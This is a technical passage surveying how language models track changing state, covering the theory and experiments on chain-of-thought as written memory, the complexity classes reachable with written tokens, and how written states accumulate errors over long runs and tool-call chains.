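Real programs are also harder to track because the text doesn't always determine what an update did. A branch may depend on a random number or on a reply from another system. If a program runs `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, a reader has to give each order of the two values a probability of one half. If the program then prints `a` and the output is the old value, the reader knows that no swap took place.

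Tracking such a program means carrying forward a probability *b*(*q*) for every possible state *q*. When a print rules out all states except those in a set *R*, the new probability of each remaining state is

$$b'(q) = \frac{b(q)}{\sum_{k \in R} b(k)}$$

The division makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. An affine recurrent model such as DeltaNet can't perform it within its update, because the divisor depends on the old state and the update's matrix may depend only on the current input. The model could postpone the division until the output step, but then the numbers in its state shrink. If each print rules out half of the remaining probability, the total is below 10⁻³⁰ after 100 prints, and rounding errors can be larger than the total itself.

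A more compact record holds one probability for each pairing of a variable with a value, which takes 25 numbers instead of 120 for five variables. When the program prints a variable, the model can write a new 1 into the table, so the numbers stay usable as long as the program regularly prints every variable. But if the program keeps swapping `b` and `c` at random and prints only `b`, the entry for `c` halves each time, even though a reader could infer its value by elimination. A nonlinear recurrent model could avoid this problem by rescaling its numbers at every step. This argument covers only these two ways of storing the probabilities, so an affine model might still learn a better one.

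## Chain-of-thought as written memory

A recurrent model carries its state forward in a vector. An ordinary transformer has no such vector, but it can write the state into its output and read it back. This kind of chain-of-thought splits one long computation into many short ones. At each step, the model reads the last state it wrote, applies the next update and writes the result.

### Four updates worked both ways

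Take the opening boxes example and add a fourth instruction, which moves the contents of Box 1 to Box 0. The question is now what Box 0 contains. A model that writes down every change could produce the text on the right:

| Update | Written state |
|---|---|
| Put the watch into Box 1 | Box 1: peach, watch |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | Box 2: clock |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | Box 0: nothing. Box 1: peach, watch, apple |
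| Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 0 | Box 0: peach, watch, apple. Box 1: nothing |

To write the last line, the model only has to copy three objects from the line above and put them under a different box number. It doesn't have to go back to the opening description or work out again how the watch and the apple ended up in the same box as the peach.

Without a written chain of thought, the model has to work out the final state in the single pass that produces the first word of its answer. Applying one update per layer would take four layers in sequence. Combining the starting state and the four updates in pairs would take three rounds. Both fit easily into the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but the model still has only 32 layers when the text contains four hundred updates.

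Now suppose the four written lines take 40 tokens. The model makes 41 passes to produce them and the first word of the answer, and each pass can build on the token from the pass before. The longest possible chain of dependent steps is therefore 41 × 32 = 1,312. With 400 updates of ten tokens each, it is 4,001 × 32 = 128,032. The number of available steps now grows with the number of updates.

However, a chain that long has to pass through the single token the model chooses at the end of each pass. The lower layers in later passes can't use anything the model worked out in its top layers but didn't write down. A note such as "Box 1 has changed" would give the model more passes but no record of what Box 1 contains.

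Written reasoning helped Llama 3 70B, the strongest open model that Rezaee and colleagues tested, in LinearWorld, where people on a line swap places. After ten swaps, the model scored 52% without written reasoning and 84% with it (guessing gives 50%). Written reasoning also raised GPT-3.5's score after one swap from 54% to 85%, but after two swaps GPT-3.5 scored only 56% even with it. The benefit therefore depends on the model applying each update reliably.

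### What additional steps make possible

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the amount of text it writes, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The table gives the main results for an input of length *n*:

| Written tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | Only problems in L, which need very little working memory |
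| In proportion to *n* | At least every problem with a fixed, finite number of states |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also cites the result that transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer program can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The third row is the most relevant to state tracking because it includes permutations of five objects, which a single pass probably can't compose at every length. Rezaee and colleagues cite a related 2024 proof by Zhiyuan Li and co-authors that transformers can solve inherently serial problems by using their own text as memory.

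The proofs use the written text much as the boxes example does. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the proofs typically have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The generated tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape. The transformer adds up the machine's past movements to find its current position on the tape, then carries out the next step.

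Writing a logarithmic number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary adds very little, because it doesn't take the model beyond TC⁰. Suppose the vocabulary has two symbols and the model writes ten of them for 1,000 updates. It could write only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different texts, and a constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel to find the one the model would produce. The same argument works for any number of updates.

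Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that from a linear number upwards, writing more always makes additional problems solvable. If CoT(*r*) is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with about *r*(*n*) written tokens, then for every reasonable *r*(*n*) ≥ *n* and every ε > 0,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}\big(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\big)$$

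Comparisons with Turing machines had already implied that *r*⁹ tokens let a model solve more problems than *r* tokens do. Le and colleagues extend this result to any small increase in tokens by padding the inputs with meaningless symbols. If a small increase added nothing, the padding would imply that the next increase also added nothing, and so on up to *r*⁹, which contradicts the known result.

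The theorem guarantees that each increase helps with some problem, but that problem needn't involve tracking a state. For a fixed number of states, a linear number of tokens is already enough. As with the results on depth, training may not find suitable weights.

### How many written steps are necessary

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, to track a light switch that may flip at each of *n* updates, a model must write a number of tokens that grows at least in proportion to *n*. The proof applies to an idealised transformer in which each attention head reads exactly one position.

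The proof fixes some of the updates in advance, chosen so that each vector in the model depends on only a few of the remaining updates. If the written text is short compared with the input, fixing a few more updates determines every written token and the answer, even though some updates have still not been fixed. This cannot happen if the model tracks a light switch correctly, because any single flip changes the result.

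The same method divides all problems with a finite number of states into two groups. The idealised transformer needs no written steps for problems that constant-depth circuits without counting gates can solve (the class AC⁰), such as the basic boxes task, which only overwrites locations. It needs a linear number of written steps for all the others, including the light switch and swaps among five objects.

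These bounds apply to the worst case and idealised attention. Ordinary attention can in theory count all the flips in one layer. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn to solve such problems with much shorter texts.

Earlier work by Hahn and Rofin, cited by Amiri and colleagues, suggests that a transformer would have difficulty learning to track the state without written steps. They found that functions that depend on every input at once require very finely tuned weights. Written steps avoid this because each one depends on only a few tokens. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of up to 500 bits, with one bit for each possible flip. The models succeeded when they wrote the state after every update, every second update or every third, but failed with longer gaps.

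Extra tokens without content helped much less. Amiri and colleagues replaced the written states with rows of dots, which give the model more positions to compute in but no record to read. The dots didn't extend the lengths the models could learn, even when they far outnumbered the updates. In the idealised transformer, the number of dots needed for the light switch grows faster than any polynomial.

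### Where a trained model represents the state

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, examined the internal workings of small transformers that write out every state. They used the same three 60-state systems as Merrill and colleagues, including the even permutations of five objects. Each input lists all the updates, then a colon, then the states so far, and the model must add the next state.

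The models learned all three systems almost perfectly, on chains up to 100 times as long as the number of layers. A transformer that produced pause tokens instead of states failed on longer chains. In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues trained models that write states on chains built from only some of the 60 updates, then tested them on chains that mixed all 60. The models passed. A method that relied only on patterns in the updates should have failed, so the models were probably reading their written states.

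Activation patching showed that the feedforward networks did most of the computation, in two places. The first layer's network prepared the next update at that update's position. Attention then carried the update to the last written state, where the networks in the late layers combined the two. The final layer contributed 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. Between steps, the written token holds the state, so the model doesn't have to preserve it in its vectors over long text.

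The attention heads also have to find the right update in the list. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the last written state to the next update, a probe's accuracy at identifying that update fell from above 90% to almost zero. Finding the right update is thus a separate task from applying it, and an error in either can make the next state wrong.

#### How well the neurons identify the state

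Zhang and colleagues then sorted the neurons of the feedforward networks by state. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of an update and a previous state, and 60 of them lead to each next state. They assigned a neuron to a state if at least 12 of its 60 strongest pairs led there, compared with one expected by chance. By this lenient standard, 90.0% of the final layer's neurons belonged to a state, as did 79.6% in the layer below and 38.7% in the one below that. For 15.5% of the final layer's neurons, all 60 of the strongest pairs led to the same state.

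The "nearly 100% accuracy" that the abstract reports for these sets of neurons refers to how much the active sets overlap. At any given step, the overlap is almost complete when two texts lead to the same state and almost zero when they lead to different states. A more direct comparison is between the neurons active at a step and those assigned to the correct state. Of the active neurons, 79.7% belonged to that state (precision), but only 25.3% of the state's neurons were active (recall). Zhang and colleagues attribute the low recall to the model using different neurons at different steps. If so, it has learned something less uniform than a single rule for every step.

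#### Skipped steps

In another version, Zhang and colleagues randomly left out intermediate states from the training texts. A linear probe at the last written state could then recover each of the next three states, with the later ones appearing in higher layers. When the researchers suppressed the first of these states, the probe could no longer find the second. The model therefore seemed to apply several updates one after another within a single pass, unlike the permutation models of Li and colleagues, which combined updates in a scan. Amiri and colleagues' models could manage a gap of about the same size, though on a different task.

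#### False written states

Zhang and colleagues also inserted errors into the written text. A false state anywhere except at the end made almost no difference, because the model relied on the most recent one. A false last state reduced accuracy to 1.7%. This is what one would expect from a model that applies the correct update to whatever it reads, since in these systems a wrong starting state always leads to a wrong result. (Random guessing would also score about 1.7%, so the score alone doesn't prove it.)

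The model's accuracy rose to 89.6% after training on texts with a false last state. It had learned to attend to the written state before the false one. The model had already computed the correct next state in its vector at that position, and the inserted error changed only the text, not the vector. Blocking this attention in the final layer reduced the probe's accuracy for the correct new state from above 90% to nearly zero.

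A vector can therefore still hold the correct state when the text contradicts it. Recovery is harder when the model computed the state wrongly, because the vector at the earlier position would be wrong too. The learned repair should help mainly when the model computes the right state but a random choice of token, or someone else's edit, puts a different one in the text.

#### Longer chains

Even when the model wrote out every state, its accuracy fell on chains longer than those it was trained on. After training on chains of up to 20 updates, it was right on 99% of chains with 20 updates, 87% with 22, 24% with 24 and none with 30. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 100% at all these lengths. Too few layers can't be the reason, since each step still applies just one update. The model may be failing to find the next update in the list, but the experiments don't establish this.

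### Moving a vector from a written solution to a direct answer

A model that solves a problem in writing but fails when it has to answer immediately may do better if the second run receives a vector from the first. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tried this with school mathematics problems in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They saved the vector at every token of a written solution. They then asked the same question, told the model to give only the answer, and replaced the vector at the last token of that prompt with one of the saved vectors.

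Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 8.7% when it answered directly. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one replacement led to the correct answer, including many where the written solution had been wrong. But nearly 3,000 replacements were tried per problem, so a single success means little. Random vectors of the same length also restored the answer in 20.7% of the cases where a replacement had worked.

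After the replacement, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out a full solution, despite the instruction not to, and 10.8% of the time when it gave only an answer. Vectors from the first quarter of the written solution worked best, although little of the calculation is complete by then. Mehrafarin and colleagues read this as evidence that early vectors contain information for solving the task. But many of the successful replacements may just have made the model start writing out a solution, rather than supplying it with a result.

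#### The 25-task study

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends the experiment to 25 tasks, with replacements in the late layers. On average, 17% of the vectors from the written reasoning led to the correct answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks do include state tracking. In Tracking Shuffled Objects, three, five or seven people exchange objects in pairs, much as in HandSwap, and the model chooses what one of them holds at the end. The figures are in per cent:

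| | Llama, 3 objects | 5 | 7 | Qwen, 3 objects | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 20 | 14 | 33 | 20 | 14 |
| Direct answer | 33 | 16 | 16 | 27 | 19 | 13 |
| Answer after written reasoning | 63 | 58 | 45 | 82 | 84 | 74 |
| Vectors that lead to the correct answer | 16 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Direct answers are no better than guesses, while written reasoning helps a great deal. But substituting a single vector from that reasoning succeeds less often than guessing would. The success rate can fall below chance because runs with no readable answer count as failures. Some of the successes must also be luck, since a replacement that makes the model pick at random will sometimes produce the correct answer. In Qwen, 46% of replacements succeeded on tasks with two possible answers, compared with 22% on the others.

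For each question, the study also averages the vectors that led to the correct answer and subtracts half the average of those that didn't. It then rotates the vector at the end of the direct prompt to point in the direction of the result. This raised accuracy over the 25 tasks from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Written reasoning scored 69% and 77%, respectively. On the shuffled objects, Llama reached 86%, 72% and 56%, and Qwen 85%, 77% and 62%.

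These gains are hard to interpret because the method uses the correct answer to sort the vectors. If the answer is option B, the first group consists of vectors that made the model output B, and their average may just push the model towards B. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task brought no overall improvement, which fits this explanation. One could test it by sorting the vectors by a particular wrong answer. If the resulting direction produced that wrong answer as often as the original direction produced the correct one, the method would be transferring a choice of answer and not a solution.

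#### What the replacements say about the missing state

As with the card puzzles, a successful replacement doesn't show that the original direct run contained the correct state. If the model answers correctly right after the replacement, the original run had probably not computed the state or had lost it. If it writes several steps before answering, it may have computed the state only after the replacement, so the success doesn't show why the original run failed.

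The 25-task study allows up to 400 tokens after each replacement and doesn't separate immediate answers from longer ones. Its 17% and 28% figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often the state was missing or unread.

Failed replacements are just as ambiguous. A vector taken from a word such as "then" may never have contained the state, and a vector inserted in a late layer may have too few layers after it for the model to use it. The replacement also transfers only a vector, without the written text. In the boxes example, the final line lists the contents of Box 0 across several tokens, and a model that writes its answer can attend to all of them. A single vector needn't contain the whole list, even when the written state is correct.

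A more informative experiment would use vectors from the middle of a written solution and require an immediate answer. For example, the vector could come from just after the second of four swaps. If the direct run then outputs the object the person held at that point, the vector carries the current state. If it outputs the final object, the model had already computed the final state before writing out the remaining swaps.

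## How written states go wrong over long runs

A written state helps only if the model writes it correctly and then reads the right copy of it. Take the third instruction of the four-update example, which moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The states written so far put the peach and the watch in Box 1. The run can now go wrong in five ways:

- The model misreads the update and, for example, moves the apple to Box 2.
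- It miscopies the last state. It writes "Box 1: peach, apple" and loses the watch.
- It reads an outdated copy. If it takes the contents of Box 1 from the opening description, it also writes "Box 1: peach, apple".
- It skips the instruction and continues with the fourth.
- It runs out of tokens before it reaches the answer.

Miscopying and reading an outdated copy produce the same text here, so the output alone doesn't show which one happened. If the model skips the instruction, its final answer is still correct, because the apple stays in Box 0 and the fourth instruction moves the peach and the watch there.

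Such lucky answers occur in practice. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write every variable after each line of a Python program. On CruxEval, the model got the output right for 78.7% of programs, and both the output and the written steps right for 75.5%.

### Wrong commands and wrong states in code

*CWM* (2025) presents a language model, also called CWM, trained on records of running Python programs. It writes each line of code in the order the program would run it, along with the values of the variables, using two dots for any value that hasn't changed. On CruxEval, this format gave 88% accuracy, while reasoning in ordinary language gave 94%, so a strict record of the state isn't always more accurate.

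In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) tested CWM on the permutation programs from *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*. Each program sets five variables, then runs 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 commands such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. CWM writes a command, then all five values, then the next command. An answer counts as correct only if all five final values are right.

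Accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 commands, even though the full state was written out after every step. The errors typically began when CWM wrote the wrong command. In one example with three variables, the values were 6, 8, 6 and the next line of the program was `a, b, c = b, a, c`. CWM wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b` instead. It then applied that command correctly and got 6, 6, 8 instead of the correct 8, 6, 6.

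To separate the two kinds of error, Rahmani inserted the correct command at every step and let CWM write only the values. Accuracy at 128 commands was then 90%, or about one wrong state in 1,200 updates if the model never repairs a wrong state. CWM therefore applies commands very reliably but has much more trouble copying the right one from the program. The test can't show whether CWM misreads a command or loses its place in the list, because inserting the correct command fixes both.

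Rahmani also tested GPT-5, which got worse with length too. But Rahmani instructed it to output only the final values, so its scores are weak evidence about written states.

#### Strings and token limits

Many of CWM's errors on ordinary programs involve strings (pieces of text). Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the outputs that CWM got wrong. In a controlled test, Rahmani nested simple functions. CWM got all 70 cases right with five nested functions on numbers, lists or other non-string data. With string functions, its accuracy fell from 75% for two functions to 25% for five. It had handled these string functions correctly 95.3% of the time on their own, so its accuracy for five would have been about 79% if the errors were independent.

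Rahmani attributes this to how the text is divided into tokens. The characters "-." form one token by themselves, but in "a-.-.b" they belong to other tokens, so a model that has to split the text at "-." can't find that token. Each function can also change how its result divides into tokens, which makes the next step harder. The comparison with other data isn't entirely fair, however, because several of the non-string functions return their input unchanged.

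Written states can also exceed the token limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, CWM failed to finish 0.8% of the CruxEval programs and 4.1% of those from HumanEval, another set of Python problems. These unfinished programs made up almost half of its failures on HumanEval. One cause was long loops, which add a new state at every pass.

### Mistakes that make later mistakes more likely

A wrong state usually makes all later states wrong, but it may also make the model less reliable at updating. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and replies with the new running total. Its earlier replies stay in the text.

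All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, even Qwen3 32B made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models in both families stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required the same knowledge from every model.

Sinha and colleagues also measured *turn accuracy*, which measures only whether the new total follows from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. Errors carried over from earlier turns can't lower this score, but it still fell over the course of a run.

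Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the models in their size comparison did worse than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after an error-free history but also got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to follow a series of mistakes with another mistake.

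The experimenters chose the errors, so task difficulty can't explain this result, though it could explain similar patterns in ordinary runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that *agents*, models that act over many steps, often make more errors after a first one, but notes that a difficult task may cause both.

#### What reduces the effect

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Their reasoning texts didn't refer to those answers, so the models may have ignored them rather than found and corrected the errors.

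Removing old turns from the text also helped models without reasoning, and keeping fewer recent turns helped more. This works because the next total depends only on the latest total and the new word. Asking models to check their previous total worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up its available text sooner, and Qwen3's reasoning models made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

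Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in one turn and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 got beyond six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Addition can in theory be done in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices, but reasoning again helped substantially.

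#### Constant and rising error rates

Errors in long calculations don't always reinforce each other. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) studied mistakes in carrying digits during long additions and found that, for some models, a constant and independent chance of error at each difficult carry fits the results well.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose an error rate that rises with every step, ε(*d*) = ε₀ + *cd*. The probability of *m* steps without an error is then at most

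$$\exp\left(-m\,\varepsilon_0 - \frac{c\,m(m+1)}{2}\right)$$

Their fit implies values of about ε₀ = 0.02 and *c* = 0.001 for GPT-4o. These give scores of 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30, close to the model's actual 78% and 34% on permutation puzzles. A constant error rate that matched the 10-step score would give 47% at 30 steps. But the researchers chose the values to fit these scores, so the agreement doesn't confirm the formula. The puzzles also require the model to find the moves that lead to a target order, and longer solutions are harder both to find and to track.

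### Long runs with tools

Studies from 2026 also follow models through long chains of tool calls. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 checksum through 196 dependent calls. In the main version, the tools did the arithmetic without error, so the model only had to call them in the right order and pass on four 32-bit numbers.

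Of 105 logged sessions with one provider, 21 ended with the correct checksum, 13 with a wrong one and 71 with none. Pai and Xian report success on a majority of completed runs, which leaves out the 71 (some of them aborted test runs). The most common first error was miscopying the state. The four numbers have to change places after each round, and the model put them in the wrong order. Seven long runs skipped from round 39 to round 48, which no successful run did. Other runs stopped early.

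Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the text made the model fail, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns helps, but their running total fits into the latest reply, while the MD5 procedure also requires the model to keep its place among 64 rounds. Moving the reasoning into ordinary messages instead of removing it didn't help, so the format the model learned in training probably matters too.

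Newer models still get worse over longer tasks. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) sorted the errors of agents that analyse data over many turns. Problems with memory or earlier results caused 52% to 69% of failures, with GPT-5.4 at the low end. The most common error was applying a correct step to a wrong earlier result. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On sequences with 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (working in Claude Code) scored about a fifth of what they scored on short ones. Longer scenes also contain more code that can fail, so this is only indirect evidence about how well models keep track of state.

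### What different written records cost

Suppose there are seven boxes with two objects each and 100 updates. A box's label, punctuation and line break take 4 tokens, and each object takes 2 with its comma, so one box takes 8 tokens and all seven take 56. Each update changes 4/3 boxes on average, as in the boxes task, and those take about 10.7 tokens to write.

| Written record | Tokens for 100 updates | Updates to combine at once | Latest copy of a box's contents |
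|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes after every update | 5,600 | 1 | In the last state |
| Only the changed boxes | about 1,070 | 1 | In the last line about that box |
| All boxes after every tenth update | 560 | 10 | In the last summary, possibly out of date |
| Changed boxes, plus all boxes after every tenth update | about 1,630 | 1 | Within the last ten updates |

If the model also copies each instruction, as CWM copies each command, every update takes about ten more tokens. The full record would then reach an 8,000-token limit after about 121 updates, and the record of changes would reach it after about 387.

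Recording only changes takes less text, but the model has to search for the latest line about a box, and older lines about the same box can interfere. The chance that none of the last 20 updates touched a given box is about 1.5%, so with seven boxes there is a roughly one in ten chance that at least one has no line from the last 20 updates. Deleting all but the most recent text would then lose the record of that box's contents. If the model writes out the full state instead, deleting everything older is safe as long as that state is correct.

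Summarizing the state after every tenth update requires the least text because the model works out most of the changes without writing them down. This may reduce accuracy, since transformers that learned to follow permutation programs did worse as the printed values became less frequent. Recording the changes between summaries avoids this problem with about 30% as much text as the full record.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared similar formats on CruxEval, where programs are short:

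| Format | Correct output, % | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 49.3 | 1 |
| All variables after every line | 78.7 | 10.8 |
| Changed variables only | 79.7 | 11.8 |
| One state, replaced after every line | 73.3 | 8.3 |
| One state, replaced after 1 to 10 lines | 60.8 | 2.9 |

Writing only the changes lost no accuracy on these short programs. Keeping a single state and overwriting it at each step did worse on them, but it did better on long programs and succeeded on runs of up to 14,000 steps. The model's input contains only the current state, so the model can't use an outdated copy by mistake and the text doesn't grow. However, the state has to contain everything the next step needs. In a loop over the letters a, b, a, the current letter doesn't show whether the loop is at its beginning or end, so the researchers added a counter. A summary of the boxes likewise has to include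 the number of the last instruction it covers.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) applies the same idea to general reasoning. The model regularly summarizes its text and continues from the summary, on the hypothesis that it reasons better with a short text than a long one. However, an error in the summary is more serious because the model can no longer check it against the original text.

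### Finding an error by correcting a written state

Because a written state is ordinary text, an experimenter can correct it without touching the model's vectors. Suppose the model writes "Box 1: peach, watch" after the third update, without the apple, and then gives the final contents of Box 0 as the peach and the watch. The following procedure can locate the error:

1. Compute the correct states with a program and find the first written state that differs. Here it is the third.
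2. Replace that state with the correct one, delete everything after it and let the model continue.
3. If the answer is now right, the remaining steps work. If a new error appears, correct that one too and count the corrections.
4. Go back to the state before the error, insert a correct copy of the next instruction and let the model write the state again. If the apple appears, the model had probably misread or skipped the instruction. If it is still missing, the fault more likely lies in applying the instruction or copying the state.

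As a control, the experimenter should also let the model continue from the same points without correction, because a second attempt may succeed by chance.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows why step 2 should replace the wrong state instead of adding a note about it. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, received 400 records one at a time and began each reply with the number received so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 replies. When Serval raised one written count by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message also stated the correct count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

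In a harder version, irrelevant text before each message made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. No run went wrong when the correct count came before every message, but 19 did when neutral text of the same length took its place. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered and later went wrong again, one recovered only briefly and five never recovered. The last run ended too soon to judge. The wrong counts were still in the text, and the irrelevant text kept coming, so either could have caused the relapses.

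Pai and Xian run the correction test in reverse. They take the first wrong value that the model passed to a tool, put it into an otherwise correct MD5 program, and compare the resulting checksum with the model's. A small error changes the whole checksum, so a match is strong evidence that this one wrong value explains the wrong answer.

Both tests identify the faulty step but not its cause inside the model. Finding out why the apple is missing would still take a probe and an intervention at the point where the model ended the list for Box 1.
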